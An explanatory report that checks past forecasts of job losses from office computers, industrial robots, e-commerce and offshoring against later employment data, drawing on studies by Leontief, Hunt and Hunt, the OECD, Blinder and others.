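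Projecting too many farm and factory workers also makes the projected shares of other groups too low, because shares have to add up to 100. A fairer test leaves out craft workers, operatives, labourers and farm workers and compares only the remaining groups. On this measure, Leontief and Duchin did well with both professionals and clerical workers. They expected professionals to rise from 25 to 30 percent by 1995, and the figure in 2000 was 31 percent. They expected clerical workers to fall from 28 to 21 percent, and the figure in 2000 was 23 percent.

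The forecast for managers is still wrong. Leontief and Duchin expected managers' share of this smaller total to fall from 17 to 15 percent, but it was 19 percent in 2000. The forecast for clerical workers was wrong too. Their number was expected to fall slightly, from 18.0 million in 1982 to 17.8 million in 1995, but the census counted 22.6 million in 2000, up from 18.8 million in 1980.

Leontief and Duchin's projection for managers can look right or wrong depending on which occupational categories are used. The 1950 list makes a better comparison than the new list the Census Bureau used in 2000 because its categories are closer to theirs. For example, it counts cashiers as clerical workers, as they did, while the 2000 list puts them in sales. The 2000 list also defines management much more narrowly. CensusScope's *Industry & Occupation*, which uses that list, reports that managers outside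 farming were only about 8.6 percent of workers in 2000, which would make the projection of 8.7 percent for 1995 look almost exactly right.

### The dispute over office automation

David Roessner and colleagues at Georgia Tech made a gloomier forecast in 1984 for clerks in banking and insurance. They broke each clerical job down into six functions, such as entering data and communicating, and estimated how much time new technology would save on each. They also consulted eight experts from each industry. Finally, they extended the past growth of the two industries in a straight line to get the future workload. For banking the calculation was:

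clerks needed in 2000 = 2,001,000 at 1980 productivity × (1 − 0.588) = 824,000

Banks employed 1.1 million clerks in 1980. Roessner's team forecast that the number of clerks in insurance would fall from 924,000 to 568,000. Most of the decline would come in the 1990s, after two breakthroughs. The team expected optical scanners and voice recognition to be in widespread use by 1992, and software that could write itself by 1998.

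This forecast barely distinguishes between the types of clerk who would lose work. In banking, the work of filing clerks would take 39 percent of the time it had taken in 1980 and that of secretaries 46 percent, with nearly every other group in between. The mix of clerical jobs would therefore stay almost the same for 20 years, though it had changed quickly in the 1970s. Between 1970 and 1978, the share of bank staff who were computer operators more than doubled, while the share who were telephone operators fell by 60 percent.

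Hunt and Hunt objected that Roessner's team had assumed savings would accelerate while demand grew only linearly, as if customers would ignore large cuts in the cost of banking. They also doubted that anyone could forecast technology in such detail more than ten years ahead. They preferred a simpler study, in which Matthew Drennan of Columbia University extended recent trends in six office industries to 1990 and found clerical jobs growing more slowly than the rest.

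They themselves forecast that clerical employment would keep growing, at or slightly below the average rate for all jobs. They expected back-office jobs such as filing to do much worse, and jobs that dealt with customers to grow at about the average rate or faster. They wrote of secretarial jobs that "the absolute number of these jobs will definitely increase."

Hunt and Hunt's forecast of total clerical employment was the better one. Between 1980 and 2000 clerical employment rose by 20 percent, while total employment rose by about a third. They were also roughly right about which clerical jobs would grow, since receptionists, dispatchers and bill collectors continued to gain ground after 1980 while bookkeepers and typists lost it. Their success was not obvious to everyone at the time. The Los Angeles Times' *Clerical Workers’ Demise Exaggerated, Study Says* quoted Rob Kling, a professor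 of computer and information science who had looked at the official statistics, as "surprised that clerical workers were such a large fraction and were not declining".

### Typists, secretaries and bookkeepers

Individual occupations fared very differently. The United States had just under 1 million typists in 1980. The Bureau of Labor Statistics table *Occupations with the largest job decline, 2002-12* gives 241,000 word processors and typists for 2002 and a projection of 148,000 for 2012. The number of secretaries went from just over 4 million in 1980 to about 4.1 million in 2002, and the number of bookkeepers went from 1.8 million to about 2 million. The 1980 figures come from a census of households and the later ones mainly from a survey of employers, so small differences between them mean little. But both groups clearly grew more slowly than the workforce, which grew by about a third.

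Hunt and Hunt were barely right that the number of secretaries would increase. Leontief and Duchin, who did better on secretaries than on clerical work as a whole, expected the number to fall from 4.95 million in 1982 to 4.59 million in 1995. Their category appears to include typists, because there were far fewer secretaries alone. In 2002 there were about 4.35 million secretaries and typists, close to the number their projected decline would give if extended to that year. They assumed such high time savings that their projection may have been close partly because errors cancelled out.

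Some of the typists counted as lost probably kept their jobs under new titles. Hunt and Hunt suggest that office technology may have made job titles more general, but they found no data that could test the idea. A typist whose employer changed her title to administrative assistant would count as a loss in one occupation and a gain in another.

### The theory of routine work

The account that most economists now use to explain these changes appeared in 2003. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that computers replace workers in routine tasks and make workers more productive in tasks that call for problem-solving or complex communication. They divided work in two ways:

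| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| **Mental** | Keeping records, calculating: computers replace workers | Diagnosing illness, managing people: computers help workers |
| **Manual** | Sorting, repetitive assembly: computers replace workers | Cleaning, driving a truck: computers have little effect |

As computing gets cheaper, firms buy more of it for routine tasks. This raises demand for people whose work complements it, such as analysts who can now use figures that clerks once compiled by hand.

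To test the idea, Autor, Levy and Murnane matched a government handbook's ratings of what each occupation required to workers in census and survey data from 1960 to 1998. Industries that adopted computers faster shifted further from routine tasks to non-routine mental ones. The link was weak in the 1960s and grew stronger later, as one would expect if computers were responsible. Work also became less routine within occupations, so a secretary in 1998 did different tasks from one in 1970.

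This is good evidence about what happened, but it came after most of the change it explains. Telephone operators had been a falling share of American workers since 1950, secretaries, typists and bookkeepers since 1970, and clerical workers as a whole since 1980. The idea that computers could replace routine work was older. Simon's "repetitive eye-brain-hand sequences" are close to routine work, and Autor and Salomons's *Robocalypse Now* quotes Leontief's 1983 claim that a machine could in principle replace any worker who performs a task "by following specific instructions". But in 1960 nobody had scored occupations by how routine their work was and published the ranking.

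Ranking jobs by how routine they are would have given the wrong forecast at first. Filing, copying and bookkeeping were as routine in 1960 as in 1980, and a forecaster who used such a ranking would have predicted a decline in clerical work just before it grew by 85 percent. The theory covers which tasks a computer can take over, but the number of clerks also depends on how much paperwork people want.

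Computers may not account for the whole decline either. Middle-wage occupations, many of them routine, declined steadily before and after the late 1970s. Mechanisation, imports and changes in what people bought reduced factory employment over the same decades. Autor, Levy and Murnane partly address this objection by comparing industries, but their comparison measures how much more the heavy users of computers changed and cannot identify the cause of every lost job.

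### Foresight and trend

Most of the successful forecasts followed a trend already visible. Professionals had been a growing share of American workers since 1910. Operatives had peaked in 1950, ten years before Simon wrote. Typists are the occupation people most readily associate with the computer, but their number fell by 23 percent in the 1970s, before personal computers reached most offices. Leontief, Duchin and Roessner could all have predicted the typists' further decline from the 1980 census.

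Forecasts that the number of managers would fall went against the trend and were wrong. The Bureau of Labor Statistics made the conventional prediction that the number of managers would grow faster than average between 1986 and 2000 (Silvestri and Lukasiewicz 1987), and it was right.

The forecasts for clerical work as a whole are the strongest evidence of foresight. Its share of employment had doubled in the 40 years to 1980, yet Leontief and Duchin, Roessner's team, Drennan and the Bureau of Labor Statistics all expected clerks to make up a smaller share of staff in the industries that employed them. The long rise did end. Slower growth in the 1970s and clerks' shrinking share of finance jobs had hinted at this, but simply extending the long-term trend would have missed it.

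The forecasters then overestimated the decline in the clerical share. Leontief and Duchin's forecast of 11.4 percent for 2000 was 6 points too low. Extending the growth of 1940 to 1980 in a straight line gives about 25 percent, more than 7 points too high. A forecast that the share would stay at its 1980 level would have been off by about 2 points.

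## Were the 1980s forecasts about industrial robots right?

Forecasters in the early 1980s correctly predicted which kind of worker industrial robots would displace, but they expected robots to spread faster than they did. The main forecasters agreed that these robots, which are programmable arms that move tools or parts, threatened factory painters and welders most, and machine operators and assemblers less. They disagreed about how many of these jobs would be lost and by when, and economists still disagree about how many were lost.

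The most dramatic predictions were the least specific. Hunt and Hunt (1983) collected several of them in *Human Resource Implications of Robotics* before making their own forecast. Pat Choate had predicted that 10 to 15 million manufacturing workers, and a similar number of service workers, would probably lose their existing jobs as robots spread and production moved abroad, with much of this happening before 1990. Choate did not say how many of those jobs robots would take. Other writers expected 1.5 million robot technicians by 1990, more than all the engineering and science technicians then working in the United States.

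### What robots could do

Robert Ayres and Steven Miller of Carnegie-Mellon University started from what robots could do. Their *Robotics and the Conservation of Human Resources* (1982) reports an April 1981 survey of members of the robot industry's trade association. They asked what percentage of the jobs in each occupation a robot already on the market could do, and what percentage the next generation could do with crude sight or touch. Sixteen firms answered, and their estimates varied widely, with those for painters ranging from 30 to 100 percent for existing robots.

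They applied the average answers to all of manufacturing and concluded that existing robots could theoretically replace about 1.5 million of 10.4 million metalworkers, machine operators and labourers, and that the next generation could replace about 4 million. In *Robotic Realities*, Ayres and Miller (1983) estimated that existing robots could replace up to 1.3 million and the next generation about 3 million more. Both papers say this would take at least 20 years.

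These forecasts, like the later Oxford figure of 47 percent, estimate what share of jobs is exposed to automation and give only a rough date. In one 1982 article, they called it conceivable that robots would replace almost all factory operatives by about 2010. In another from that year, which Hunt and Hunt quote, they gave the date as 2025. They were firmer in their career advice, writing that young people would have to learn marketable skills other than welding and machining.

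### What firms would buy

Hunt and Hunt thought that a theoretical number with no deadline was useless for planning. They asked how many robots American firms would actually buy by 1990 and worked out the job losses from that. For painters in the car industry, the calculation went like this:

1. Forecast the number of painting robots in car plants in 1990, using interviews, company plans and other published forecasts. They expected 1,800 if the economy grew slowly and 2,500 if it grew at its post-war average.
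2. Multiply by two, because one robot does the work of one person per shift and most plants would run robots for two shifts. That gives 3,600 to 5,000 jobs.
3. Divide by the 13,556 production painters that the car industry employed in 1980. That gives 27 to 37 percent.

They expected 50,000 to 100,000 robots across all of manufacturing, which would eliminate 100,000 to 200,000 jobs, or at most 1 percent of manufacturing employment. The table compares their percentages with the survey answers.

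| Percentage of jobs | Existing robots could do (Ayres and Miller) | Next generation could do (Ayres and Miller) | Gone by 1990, all manufacturing (Hunt and Hunt) | Gone by 1990, car industry (Hunt and Hunt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painters | 44 | 66 | 9–15 | 27–37 |
| Welders | 27 | 49 | 4–7 | 15–20 |
| Machine operators | 20 | 50 | 4–8 | 12–20 |
| Assemblers | 10 | 30 | 1–3 | 5–10 |

Both forecasts put painters at the top and assemblers at the bottom, so only the percentages can show which method was better. They can do so because the first column assumes that every firm that could use a robot has one. Hunt and Hunt noticed that the survey figures resembled their own for the car industry, and suspected that large car firms had dominated the responses.

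Hunt and Hunt also distinguished between job losses and layoffs. Even in their highest forecast, robots would eliminate 1.5 percent of painters' jobs a year, while death, disability and retirement alone would open up 2.4 percent. They therefore expected that robots would cause few layoffs, and that any loss would fall on people who did not yet have a factory job.

The Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of Congress, was more cautious than either pair. Its 1984 report, *Computerized Manufacturing Automation*, covers robots together with computer-controlled machine tools and computer-aided design. The office expected no massive change in national employment in the 1980s, but worse unemployment in regions that depended on metalworking. It expected demand to fall for operatives, labourers, clerks and most craft workers, and to rise for engineers, technicians and repairers. The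 report's employment chapter, *Effects of Programmable Automation on Employment*, criticises both forecasts based on which tasks a machine could do and forecasts based on models of whole industries. It concludes that the data could support predictions only of the direction of change.

That made the Office's forecast hard to get wrong, since operatives' share of employment had already been falling for three decades.

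### 37,000 robots

By 1991 the United States had 37,000 industrial robots, according to the Associated Press' *U.S. Playing Catch-Up in the Robotics Race* (1991). That was about a quarter below the bottom of Hunt and Hunt's range, which they had thought a reasonable minimum. The number had grown by a little over 20 percent a year since 1982, compared with the 30 to 40 percent they expected. It passed their minimum only around the end of 1994, when the trade association estimated it at 53,000, according to WardsAuto's *Record robot sales* (1995). In their highest forecast, American firms would buy 28,350 robots in 1990 alone. Even in 1998, sales were only 10,900, according to *UN World Robot Statistics 1999*.

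Hunt and Hunt were too optimistic about robots even though they had listed most of the obstacles: too few trained engineers, installations that cost more than twice as much as the robot, and managers who wanted their money back within three years. They had also reported that the number of computer-controlled machine tools, a similar technology, rose from 8,100 in the United States in 1965 to 26,700 in 1973. If robots had spread at the same pace from about 7,000 at the end of 1982, there would have been about 23,000 in 1990. This crude estimate would have been too low by about as much as the low end of their forecast was too high.

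The Commerce Department's *National Security Assessment of the U.S. Robotics Industry* attributes slow US adoption of robots mainly to an abundance of unskilled and semi-skilled workers, who cost manufacturers less than robots did. Japan, Sweden and West Germany were short of workers and bought robots sooner. Japan had 176,000 by 1991. A survey of robots' capabilities could not have predicted this difference, because its results would have been much the same in Detroit and Nagoya.

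Ayres and Miller did not commit to 1990, but their numbers were much further off for any date they mentioned. At two jobs per robot, replacing 1.3 million workers would take 650,000 robots. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 380,000 in the United States in 2023, four decades after the forecast. Ayres and Miller also expected that robots could replace almost all operatives by about 2010, but American manufacturing still had about 8 million production workers in 2010.

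### Were they the right occupations?

Robots did go to the jobs the forecasters had named. The Commerce Department reports that by 1991 car makers were using them mainly for welding, painting and handling materials. It is much harder to establish whether robots reduced the number of workers in those jobs. American manufacturing lost more than a million production jobs in the 1980s, but if each robot replaced two workers, 37,000 robots would account for only 74,000 of those losses. Recessions and imports also hit the same car plants in those years.

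Welders are the clearest case of a warning that correctly identified a task robots could do but was misleading about the future of the occupation. In 1980 American factories employed about 400,000 welders and flame cutters. In 2019 the Bureau of Labor Statistics still counted more than 400,000 welders, cutters, solderers and brazers, though this figure includes construction and repair as well as factories. One reason, which Hunt and Hunt had given, is that car-body welding on an assembly line is easy to automate, but many welders did other work or had jobs in small firms that might not have a welding robot before 1990. Someone who followed Ayres and Miller's advice in 1982 and gave up on welding would have turned away from an occupation that was still hiring nearly 40 years later.

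The forecasts of who would gain from robots were less accurate. With 37,000 robots, the forecast of 1.5 million technicians would have meant about 40 for each machine. Hunt and Hunt expected 32,000 to 64,000 new jobs in making, supplying, installing and maintaining robots, and warned that community colleges might train technicians too quickly. They estimated that American robot makers employed about 2,000 people in 1982. The Commerce Department found that the surviving companies employed 1,345 in 1989, when imports supplied at least 63 percent of the market. Experts in a survey that Hunt and Hunt used had expected imports to stay at 20 percent.

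### Three studies of what robots did

Robots were too rare in 1990 for anyone to measure their effect on employment with much confidence. Economists returned to the question in the 2010s, using the International Federation of Robotics' counts of robots by country and industry.

Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, in *Robots at Work* (2018), compared 14 industries in 17 rich countries between 1993 and 2007. Industries that add robots may differ in other ways, so they looked for a predictor of adoption that didn't depend on later events. They used the share of an industry's working hours in 1980 that went to occupations whose work robots could do by 2012, such as welding and painting. Industries with more of this work installed more robots, so a good list of tasks made in 1980 would have predicted where robots went. But Graetz and Michaels already knew which tasks robots could do.

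"Robots at Work" (Graetz and Michaels, 2018) estimates that robots added about 0.36 percentage points to annual growth in output per hour. It finds no significant fall in total employment, but low-skilled workers did a smaller share of the work.

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in *Robots and Jobs* (2020), compared 722 American local labour markets between 1990 and 2007. They gave each area a score based on the industries it started with:

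local score = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs × rise in robots per thousand workers in that industry)

Areas with many car plants get a high score for exposure to robots, and areas with mostly offices get a low one. Poor American sales might lead a car maker to buy robots, but they would also reduce employment by themselves. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore predicted each American industry's robot use from robot use in the same industry in European countries. They also checked that high-scoring areas had not already been doing worse before 1990.

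They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of the American population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. That is about 3.3 jobs lost per robot, or about 400,000 for all the robots firms added over the period. Within an area, the loss was about six jobs per robot, because part of the benefit of cheaper goods goes to people who live elsewhere. Detroit, Lansing and Saginaw, which Hunt and Hunt had listed among the centres of Michigan's car employment, were among the worst affected.

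Wolfgang Dauth, Sebastian Findeisen and colleagues applied much the same method to Germany from 1994 to 2014 in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021). They found that robots reduced manufacturing employment, but that new jobs in services fully made up for the loss. In a 2017 version of the paper, they estimated the loss at two manufacturing jobs per robot, or about 275,000 in all.

### Why the answers differ

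Part of the disagreement comes from what each study compares. An industry that buys robots can cut its prices, sell more and keep its staff while its competitors shrink, and comparisons between industries do not easily capture effects that spread from one industry to another. A comparison between areas includes local effects, such as a shop closing because a nearby factory has cut its workforce. It cannot measure the national total directly, so Acemoglu and Restrepo needed a model of trade between areas to get from six jobs lost per robot locally to 3.3 nationally.

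Differences in method explain less of the gap between the United States and Germany, since both studies score areas in nearly the same way. Germany had far more robots per worker, a large robot industry and growing exports. Its unions and works councils, through which employees have a say in how firms are run, also gave employers reasons to retrain people instead of dismissing them. So the same machines may have had different effects in the two countries.

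All three studies rely on the same robot counts, which have gaps. For the United States, the federation began breaking the total down by industry only in 2004, so the figures for the 1990s are partly reconstructed. The counts also leave out occupations, and none of the economists could link a robot's arrival to a particular welder's departure.

Hunt and Hunt's forecast that robots would eliminate 100,000 to 200,000 jobs by 1990 is still hard to score, because estimates of the jobs lost per robot differ. At two jobs per robot, which is both their own assumption and the early German estimate for manufacturing, the 37,000 robots of 1991 eliminated 74,000 jobs, and the forecast was too high. At 3.3 jobs per robot, they eliminated about 122,000, and the forecast was right, although Hunt and Hunt expected too many robots and too few jobs lost to each. If the German result for all industries held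 in the United States, the net loss was zero, but Hunt and Hunt were forecasting only the jobs eliminated and treated new jobs elsewhere as a separate calculation.

The later estimates come from years when robots were more capable, so none of these figures measures conditions in 1990. But in any forecast of displacement, a mistake about how many jobs each robot displaces can go unnoticed for decades, whereas a mistake about the number of robots is clear as soon as someone counts them.

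There is less dispute about which workers robots hurt than about whether total employment fell. In all three studies, the losses fall mainly on factory workers or the less skilled, the groups that the 1980s forecasters had named.

### Young Germans paid for it

Dauth and colleagues used records that followed individual German workers from job to job, so they could separate existing workers from new ones. Existing workers in industries that installed more robots were more likely to stay with their original employer than similar workers elsewhere. Many moved to new tasks in the same plant, and their new jobs were better by several measures. Manufacturing employment fell because firms created fewer jobs for young people entering the labour market.

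Hunt and Hunt had predicted this for the United States in 1983, fearing that new workers would "find more and more factory gates closed". Ayres and Miller similarly thought that younger workers would go first, with seniority rules protecting older ones unless the whole plant closed.

Some workers kept their jobs but earned less. In the 2017 version, robots reduced the earnings of medium-skilled workers, mainly machine operators, and raised those of managers. The operators' earnings may have fallen because German workers accepted lower pay in return for job security.

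Existing workers fared worse in the Netherlands. *Robots and Workers* (2023), by Acemoglu, Hans Koster and Ceren Ozgen, used records linking workers to their employers from 2009 to 2020. Blue-collar workers whose tasks were routine or replaceable earned less and were less likely to have a job after their employer bought robots, while their colleagues in other jobs gained. The same group was also worse off when competing firms bought robots. A list of replaceable tasks did identify the workers who lost out, including some whose own employers had not bought robots.

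## Were the predicted losers from the internet and offshoring the ones who lost?

Some of the predicted losers did lose jobs. Forecasters in the late 1990s named travel agents and postal workers, and both groups shrank, though the decline in travel agents took years. They also named shop workers, but American shops employ about as many people now as they did then. A later forecast listed the jobs that cheap communication would let companies send abroad, and for the first decade these jobs grew about as fast as other jobs.

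It was harder to predict which jobs the internet would displace than to do the same for industrial robots, which threatened a short list of factory tasks such as welding and painting. The internet threatened anyone who worked as an intermediary between buyers and sellers, and forecasters had to decide which occupations that included.

### Cutting out the middleman

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, made a detailed early attempt to predict the losers from the internet in *The Economic and Social Impact of Electronic Commerce* (1999). Its employment chapter, *Electronic Commerce, Jobs and Skills*, names travel agents, retailing and postal services as likely to be "particularly hard-hit" while the economy adjusted. It adds banking because Finland, which had moved early to electronic payments, cut more than a third of its bank jobs between 1984 and 1996. The OECD's economists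 called all these predictions speculative. They had little evidence to draw on, since online sales were less than 1 percent of retail, according to *The Emerging Digital Economy II*, a US Commerce Department report of the same period.

Another chapter, *The Impact of Electronic Commerce on the Efficiency of the Economy* (1999), estimates how much of American retailing could disappear:

1. Take everything that American consumers bought in 1992, and separate out the part of each price that went to wholesalers and retailers.
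2. Suppose that producers sold directly to consumers every kind of product that anyone was already selling online. That covers 27 percent of consumer spending, but removes only 9.6 percent of retailers' income from it, because doctors, banks and telephone companies had no retailer to cut out.
3. Suppose that half of the goods with the largest mark-ups, such as shoes and toys, went the same way. That removes another 15 percent.

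The total is about 25 percent of retail activity and 14 percent of wholesale. The OECD's economists called these assumptions extreme and did not convert the result into job losses. If employment had fallen in proportion, about 5.4 million of the 21.6 million Americans who worked in retailing in 1996 would have lost their jobs.

The method also showed no loss for video rental shops, because it counted only the mark-up on goods and these shops charge for a service. Streaming later closed nearly all of them.

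### Travel agents

Travel agents were the clearest case. The OECD's economists thought the middlemen most at risk were "human modems", who pass on information such as flight times but add little to it. Selling a ticket cost an airline about $8 through an agent and $1 over the internet. Airlines were already cutting agents' commissions, which fell from $60 in 1993 to $10 in 1998 on a $600 flight from New York to Los Angeles. Margherio, Henry and colleagues, in *The Emerging Digital Economy* (1998), a Commerce Department report, had put agents' share of airline ticket sales at about 80 percent. By another estimate, which the OECD also used, it was down to 52 percent in 1998.

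Travel agents' jobs disappeared more slowly than their commissions. In 2005 The Christian Science Monitor's *Travel agents find routes to survival* put their number at about 100,000 and reported that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected it to fall until 2012. The agency's survey of employers, which leaves out the self-employed, counted 88,480 agents in *Occupational Employment and Wages, November 2004* and 86,420 in *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2008*, a difference smaller than the survey's margin of error. These counts start in 2004, after the commission cuts and after the collapse in air travel that followed the September 2001 attacks, so they miss any jobs lost around 2000.

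The Bureau of Labor Statistics now expects little or no change in the number of travel agents between 2025 and 2035, with about 5,900 openings a year. In an occupation that is not growing, nearly all openings come from people leaving. If travel agents leave at the average rate for American workers, 11.1 percent a year, there are roughly 53,000 of them, about 40 percent fewer than in 2004. This estimate is rough because their rate may differ from the average.

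The median pay of the remaining travel agents was $50,160 in May 2025, up from about $30,600 in 2008, a gain of about 10 percent after inflation. One likely reason is that customers now book simple flights themselves and pay agents for complicated trips.

### Shops, post offices and warehouses

The OECD's figure of 21.6 million retail workers included restaurants and bars. Without them, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' payroll counts show about 15 million retail jobs in 1999 and between 15 and 16 million in 2024. Retail's share of all jobs fell from nearly 12 percent to about 10 percent, so the official projection of a slowly falling share, which the OECD's economists quoted, was a better guide than their own calculation. These totals don't show how many retail workers lost their jobs, because a department store may close while a supermarket opens and hires different people.

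The forecast for postal workers was better. They had been a shrinking share of American workers since 1986, and the OECD's economists expected e-mail to make the decline less gradual. The US Postal Service employed about 900,000 people in 1999 and fewer than 650,000 in 2024. The forecast was right about the direction, but the decline stayed gradual. The economists had noted that post offices were adjusting as employees retired, and retirement remained the main way the workforce shrank.

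They also expected online shopping to help the delivery business, but they missed the largest group of new jobs. Their list of ten new occupations in electronic commerce includes a "fulfilment specialist", who gets the product to the customer, earns $60,000 to $100,000 a year and might have a background in military procurement. Most of the people who ended up doing this work were warehouse pickers and packers, who earned much less. Employment in American warehousing rose from about half a million in 1999 to about 1.8 million in 2024.

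Amazon's early staffing figures could mislead a forecaster about how many workers online retail would need. The OECD's economists compared Amazon, which had 614 employees and $148 million in sales, with the bookseller Barnes & Noble, which had 27,200 employees and $2.8 billion in sales. They warned that the figures were not strictly comparable, but took them as a sign that online shops needed far fewer people. At that time, Amazon relied heavily on book wholesalers, whose staff did much of the picking and packing. It later built its own warehouses, and by the early 2020s it had about 1.5 million employees.

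The forecast that the internet would remove middlemen was uncertain. OECD economists cited thirteen case studies in which online trade mostly created new roles for middlemen, such as vouching for sellers whom buyers never meet, and concluded that the number of middlemen could as plausibly rise as fall.

### Which jobs could move abroad?

The internet let travellers book without an agent, and it also let American companies hire programmers in Bangalore. In 2006 the Princeton economist Alan Blinder guessed that 42 to 56 million American jobs could eventually move to other countries. *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?* (Blinder, 2007) replaced that guess with an offshorability score from 0 to 100 for each of 817 occupations.

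Blinder and a research assistant read the description of each occupation in O*NET, a database developed for the US Department of Labor, and asked up to three questions. Does the worker have to be at a particular place in the United States? If not, does the worker have to be near colleagues? If so, does the whole workplace have to stay in the country? The answers put each occupation in one of four bands:

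| Score | What the answers imply | Workers in 2004 (millions) | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76–100 | The worker could be anywhere | 8.2 | Programmers (100), telemarketers (95), bookkeepers (84) |
| 51–75 | The whole workplace could move abroad | 20.7 | Accountants (72), welders (70), team assemblers (65) |
| 26–50 | The workplace has to stay in the US | 8.8 | Stock clerks (34), sales managers (26) |
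| 0–25 | The worker has to be at a US location | 92.6 | Child care workers (0), nurses, taxi drivers |

Within each band, the score depended on how much the job needed face-to-face contact. Financial analysts, who mostly work with data, got 76. The scores only rank occupations, so a score of 50 does not mean a 50 percent chance of moving offshore.

The number of jobs counted depends on the cutoff score. A cutoff of 51 gives 22.2 percent of American jobs, a cutoff of 37 gives 25.6 percent, and one of 26 gives 29.0 percent, or 37.8 million jobs. Blinder's best guess was the upper half of this range, over "a decade or two". He says repeatedly that these jobs could move, and that only a fraction of them would.

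Other ratings of the occupations gave similar totals but quite different rankings. A human resources professional who scored the occupations separately agreed with Blinder on whether a job could move offshore at all for 587 of 799 occupations, or 73 percent. Random sorting in the same proportions would have produced agreement on about 52 percent. Blinder reports the agreement beyond chance as 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the paper's table and formula give 0.44. Among the 202 occupations that both thought could move, the rank correlation was only 0.38. For an index calculated mechanically from the database, the correlation was lower still, at 0.16, partly because the database often doesn't distinguish meeting customers from telephoning them.

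Harvard business students who repeated the exercise came closer, with a correlation of 0.60, and estimated that 21 to 42 percent of jobs could move, according to an abstract in Resource Connection's *A Replication Study of Alan Blinder's "How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?"* (2008). *Alternative Measures of Offshorability* (Blinder and Krueger, 2009) used trained coders, who read nearly 3,000 people's descriptions of their own jobs, and estimated 17 to 28 percent. The estimated share of jobs that could move was fairly stable across these studies, but the ranking of jobs by how easily they could move was not, and the ranking matters more for forecasting who will be displaced.

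### Ten years later

Blinder made one testable claim about job growth, suggesting that highly offshorable occupations might grow more slowly than the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected for 2004–14. The scores had almost no correlation with the agency's projections.

Ozimek (2019), in *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, matched Blinder's scores to census survey data for 414 occupations and found no statistically significant relationship between the scores and job growth over the following decade. This held whether or not larger occupations counted for more, and whether or not the comparison included the jobs Blinder had thought could not be moved offshore.

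Marginal Revolution's *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen* quotes a New York Times report on Ozimek's study. Of the 26 occupations with data that Blinder had called "highly offshorable", 15 grew, including actuaries, and 11 shrank, including data-entry workers. Together, the 26 lost fewer than 200,000 jobs in ten years. The next band down, which includes most factory work, gained more than 1.5 million. The top band did somewhat worse than the one below it, as Blinder's ranking implied, but its loss was far smaller than the millions of jobs many people had feared would be lost.

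The share of people working at home did rise most in the occupations that Blinder had rated easiest to offshore, and the relationship was strong and highly significant. He had correctly identified many of the jobs that people could do from a distance, but employers mostly let the same kinds of workers do them from home in the same country.

Ozimek was chief economist at Upwork, which published the study and runs an online marketplace for freelancers. Upwork earns money from remote work, so it had a reason to present it as good news. The main result is easy to check because it relies on public data and Blinder's published scores, but the study's optimistic conclusions about remote work deserve more caution.

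Nobody has a reliable count of the jobs that moved, so Ozimek looked at whether American employment grew. That measure can miss losses to people trying to enter an occupation. If a bank keeps its 500 programmers in New York and hires its next 100 in India, programming employment in America does not shrink, and any loss falls on the people who would have taken those 100 jobs.

### Was the forecast only early?

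Blinder's two decades end in 2027, so a defender could say that ten years was too soon to judge. At the time of the forecast, an article published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that companies had been sending services abroad for years and that any large loss should already have shown up. Employment in Blinder's 22 largest ranked occupations had grown by 7.7 percent between 2002 and 2005, with gains in 18 of the 22. But this growth came before the forecast, and three years is a poor test of a claim about twenty. The list also included many jobs that Blinder had rated as hard to move.

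The same article found that the number of computer programmers, the occupation at the top of the list, fell by nearly 15 percent, or 68,000 jobs. Four related occupations, including software engineers, gained about 210,000 jobs. Some of this shift may be a change of job title, and some may be a move to more complex work while simple coding went abroad.

Estimates based on actual trade also suggest a modest effect. In *Much Ado About Nothing* (2008), the economists Runjuan Liu and Daniel Trefler followed American workers year to year from 1996 to 2005, comparing those whose occupations faced more imports of services from China and India with the rest. They found small harms from these imports and slightly larger benefits from selling services to the same countries. The harms were larger in a 2011 paper that dealt more carefully with how workers choose occupations. Ten years of rising service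 imports had increased moves to lower-paid occupations by about 17 percent and moves to better-paid ones by about 4 percent. So offshoring hurt some workers even while their occupations grew.

The best evidence for the view that the forecast was early comes from after the pandemic, when many more companies had learned to manage people at a distance. Revelio Labs' *American Companies Are Offshoring High-Paying, Remote-Friendly Jobs* (2025), by Zanele Munyikwa and colleagues, uses online professional profiles to track the staff of American companies with more than 50 employees. The researchers called a role remote-friendly if an above-average share of recent job advertisements for it offered remote work. They then compared growth from 2019 to 2024:

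| Type of role | Growth abroad | Growth in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Remote-friendly | 48.7% | 34.2% |
| Other | 28.6% | 28.9% |

Companies expanded faster abroad than at home only in jobs that people could do remotely, as Blinder's reasoning would predict. The gap was wider where foreign pay was lower. Software engineers, who were near the top of Blinder's second band, were among the fastest-growing groups abroad.

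But the right-hand column shows that remote-friendly jobs grew faster in the United States than other jobs did, which counts against the forecast as a list of losers. Some of the growth abroad served foreign customers, especially in consulting, and would never have produced American jobs. The study cannot show how many Americans these companies would have hired if they had stayed at home. Revelio Labs sells workforce data and, like Upwork, has an interest in the subject, though it reached the opposite finding.

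In a 2022 Atlanta Fed survey, only about 7 percent of senior managers said that remote work was leading them to move more jobs abroad (Texas Public Radio, 2023). The Stanford economist Nick Bloom nevertheless estimated that around 15 percent of US service support jobs, including those in software development and customer service, could move overseas within the decade (Fortune, 2023). Unlike many earlier forecasts, his has a date, but he still predicted only that the jobs could move.

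Offshoring could also harm workers in ways that these job counts don't measure. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labour movement, argued that employers who could hire abroad have less need to raise pay, even if they never do. Blinder found some support for this in data from 2004. The 5.7 million workers in the most offshorable occupations earned about 14 percent less than others in the ranking with similar education. Hardly any of their jobs had moved by then, so the threat of competition might explain the gap, but so might anything else these occupations had in common.

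## What happened to the jobs rated at high risk of automation in the 2010s?

Total employment in the occupations that forecasters rated at high risk of automation kept growing in the 2010s, but more slowly than in other occupations. The best-known ratings come from *The Future of Employment* (2013), in which Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne classified 47 percent of American jobs as high risk. None of the later studies that compared such ratings with actual employment found losses on that scale, and their findings differ on how well the ratings predicted which occupations would grow slowly.

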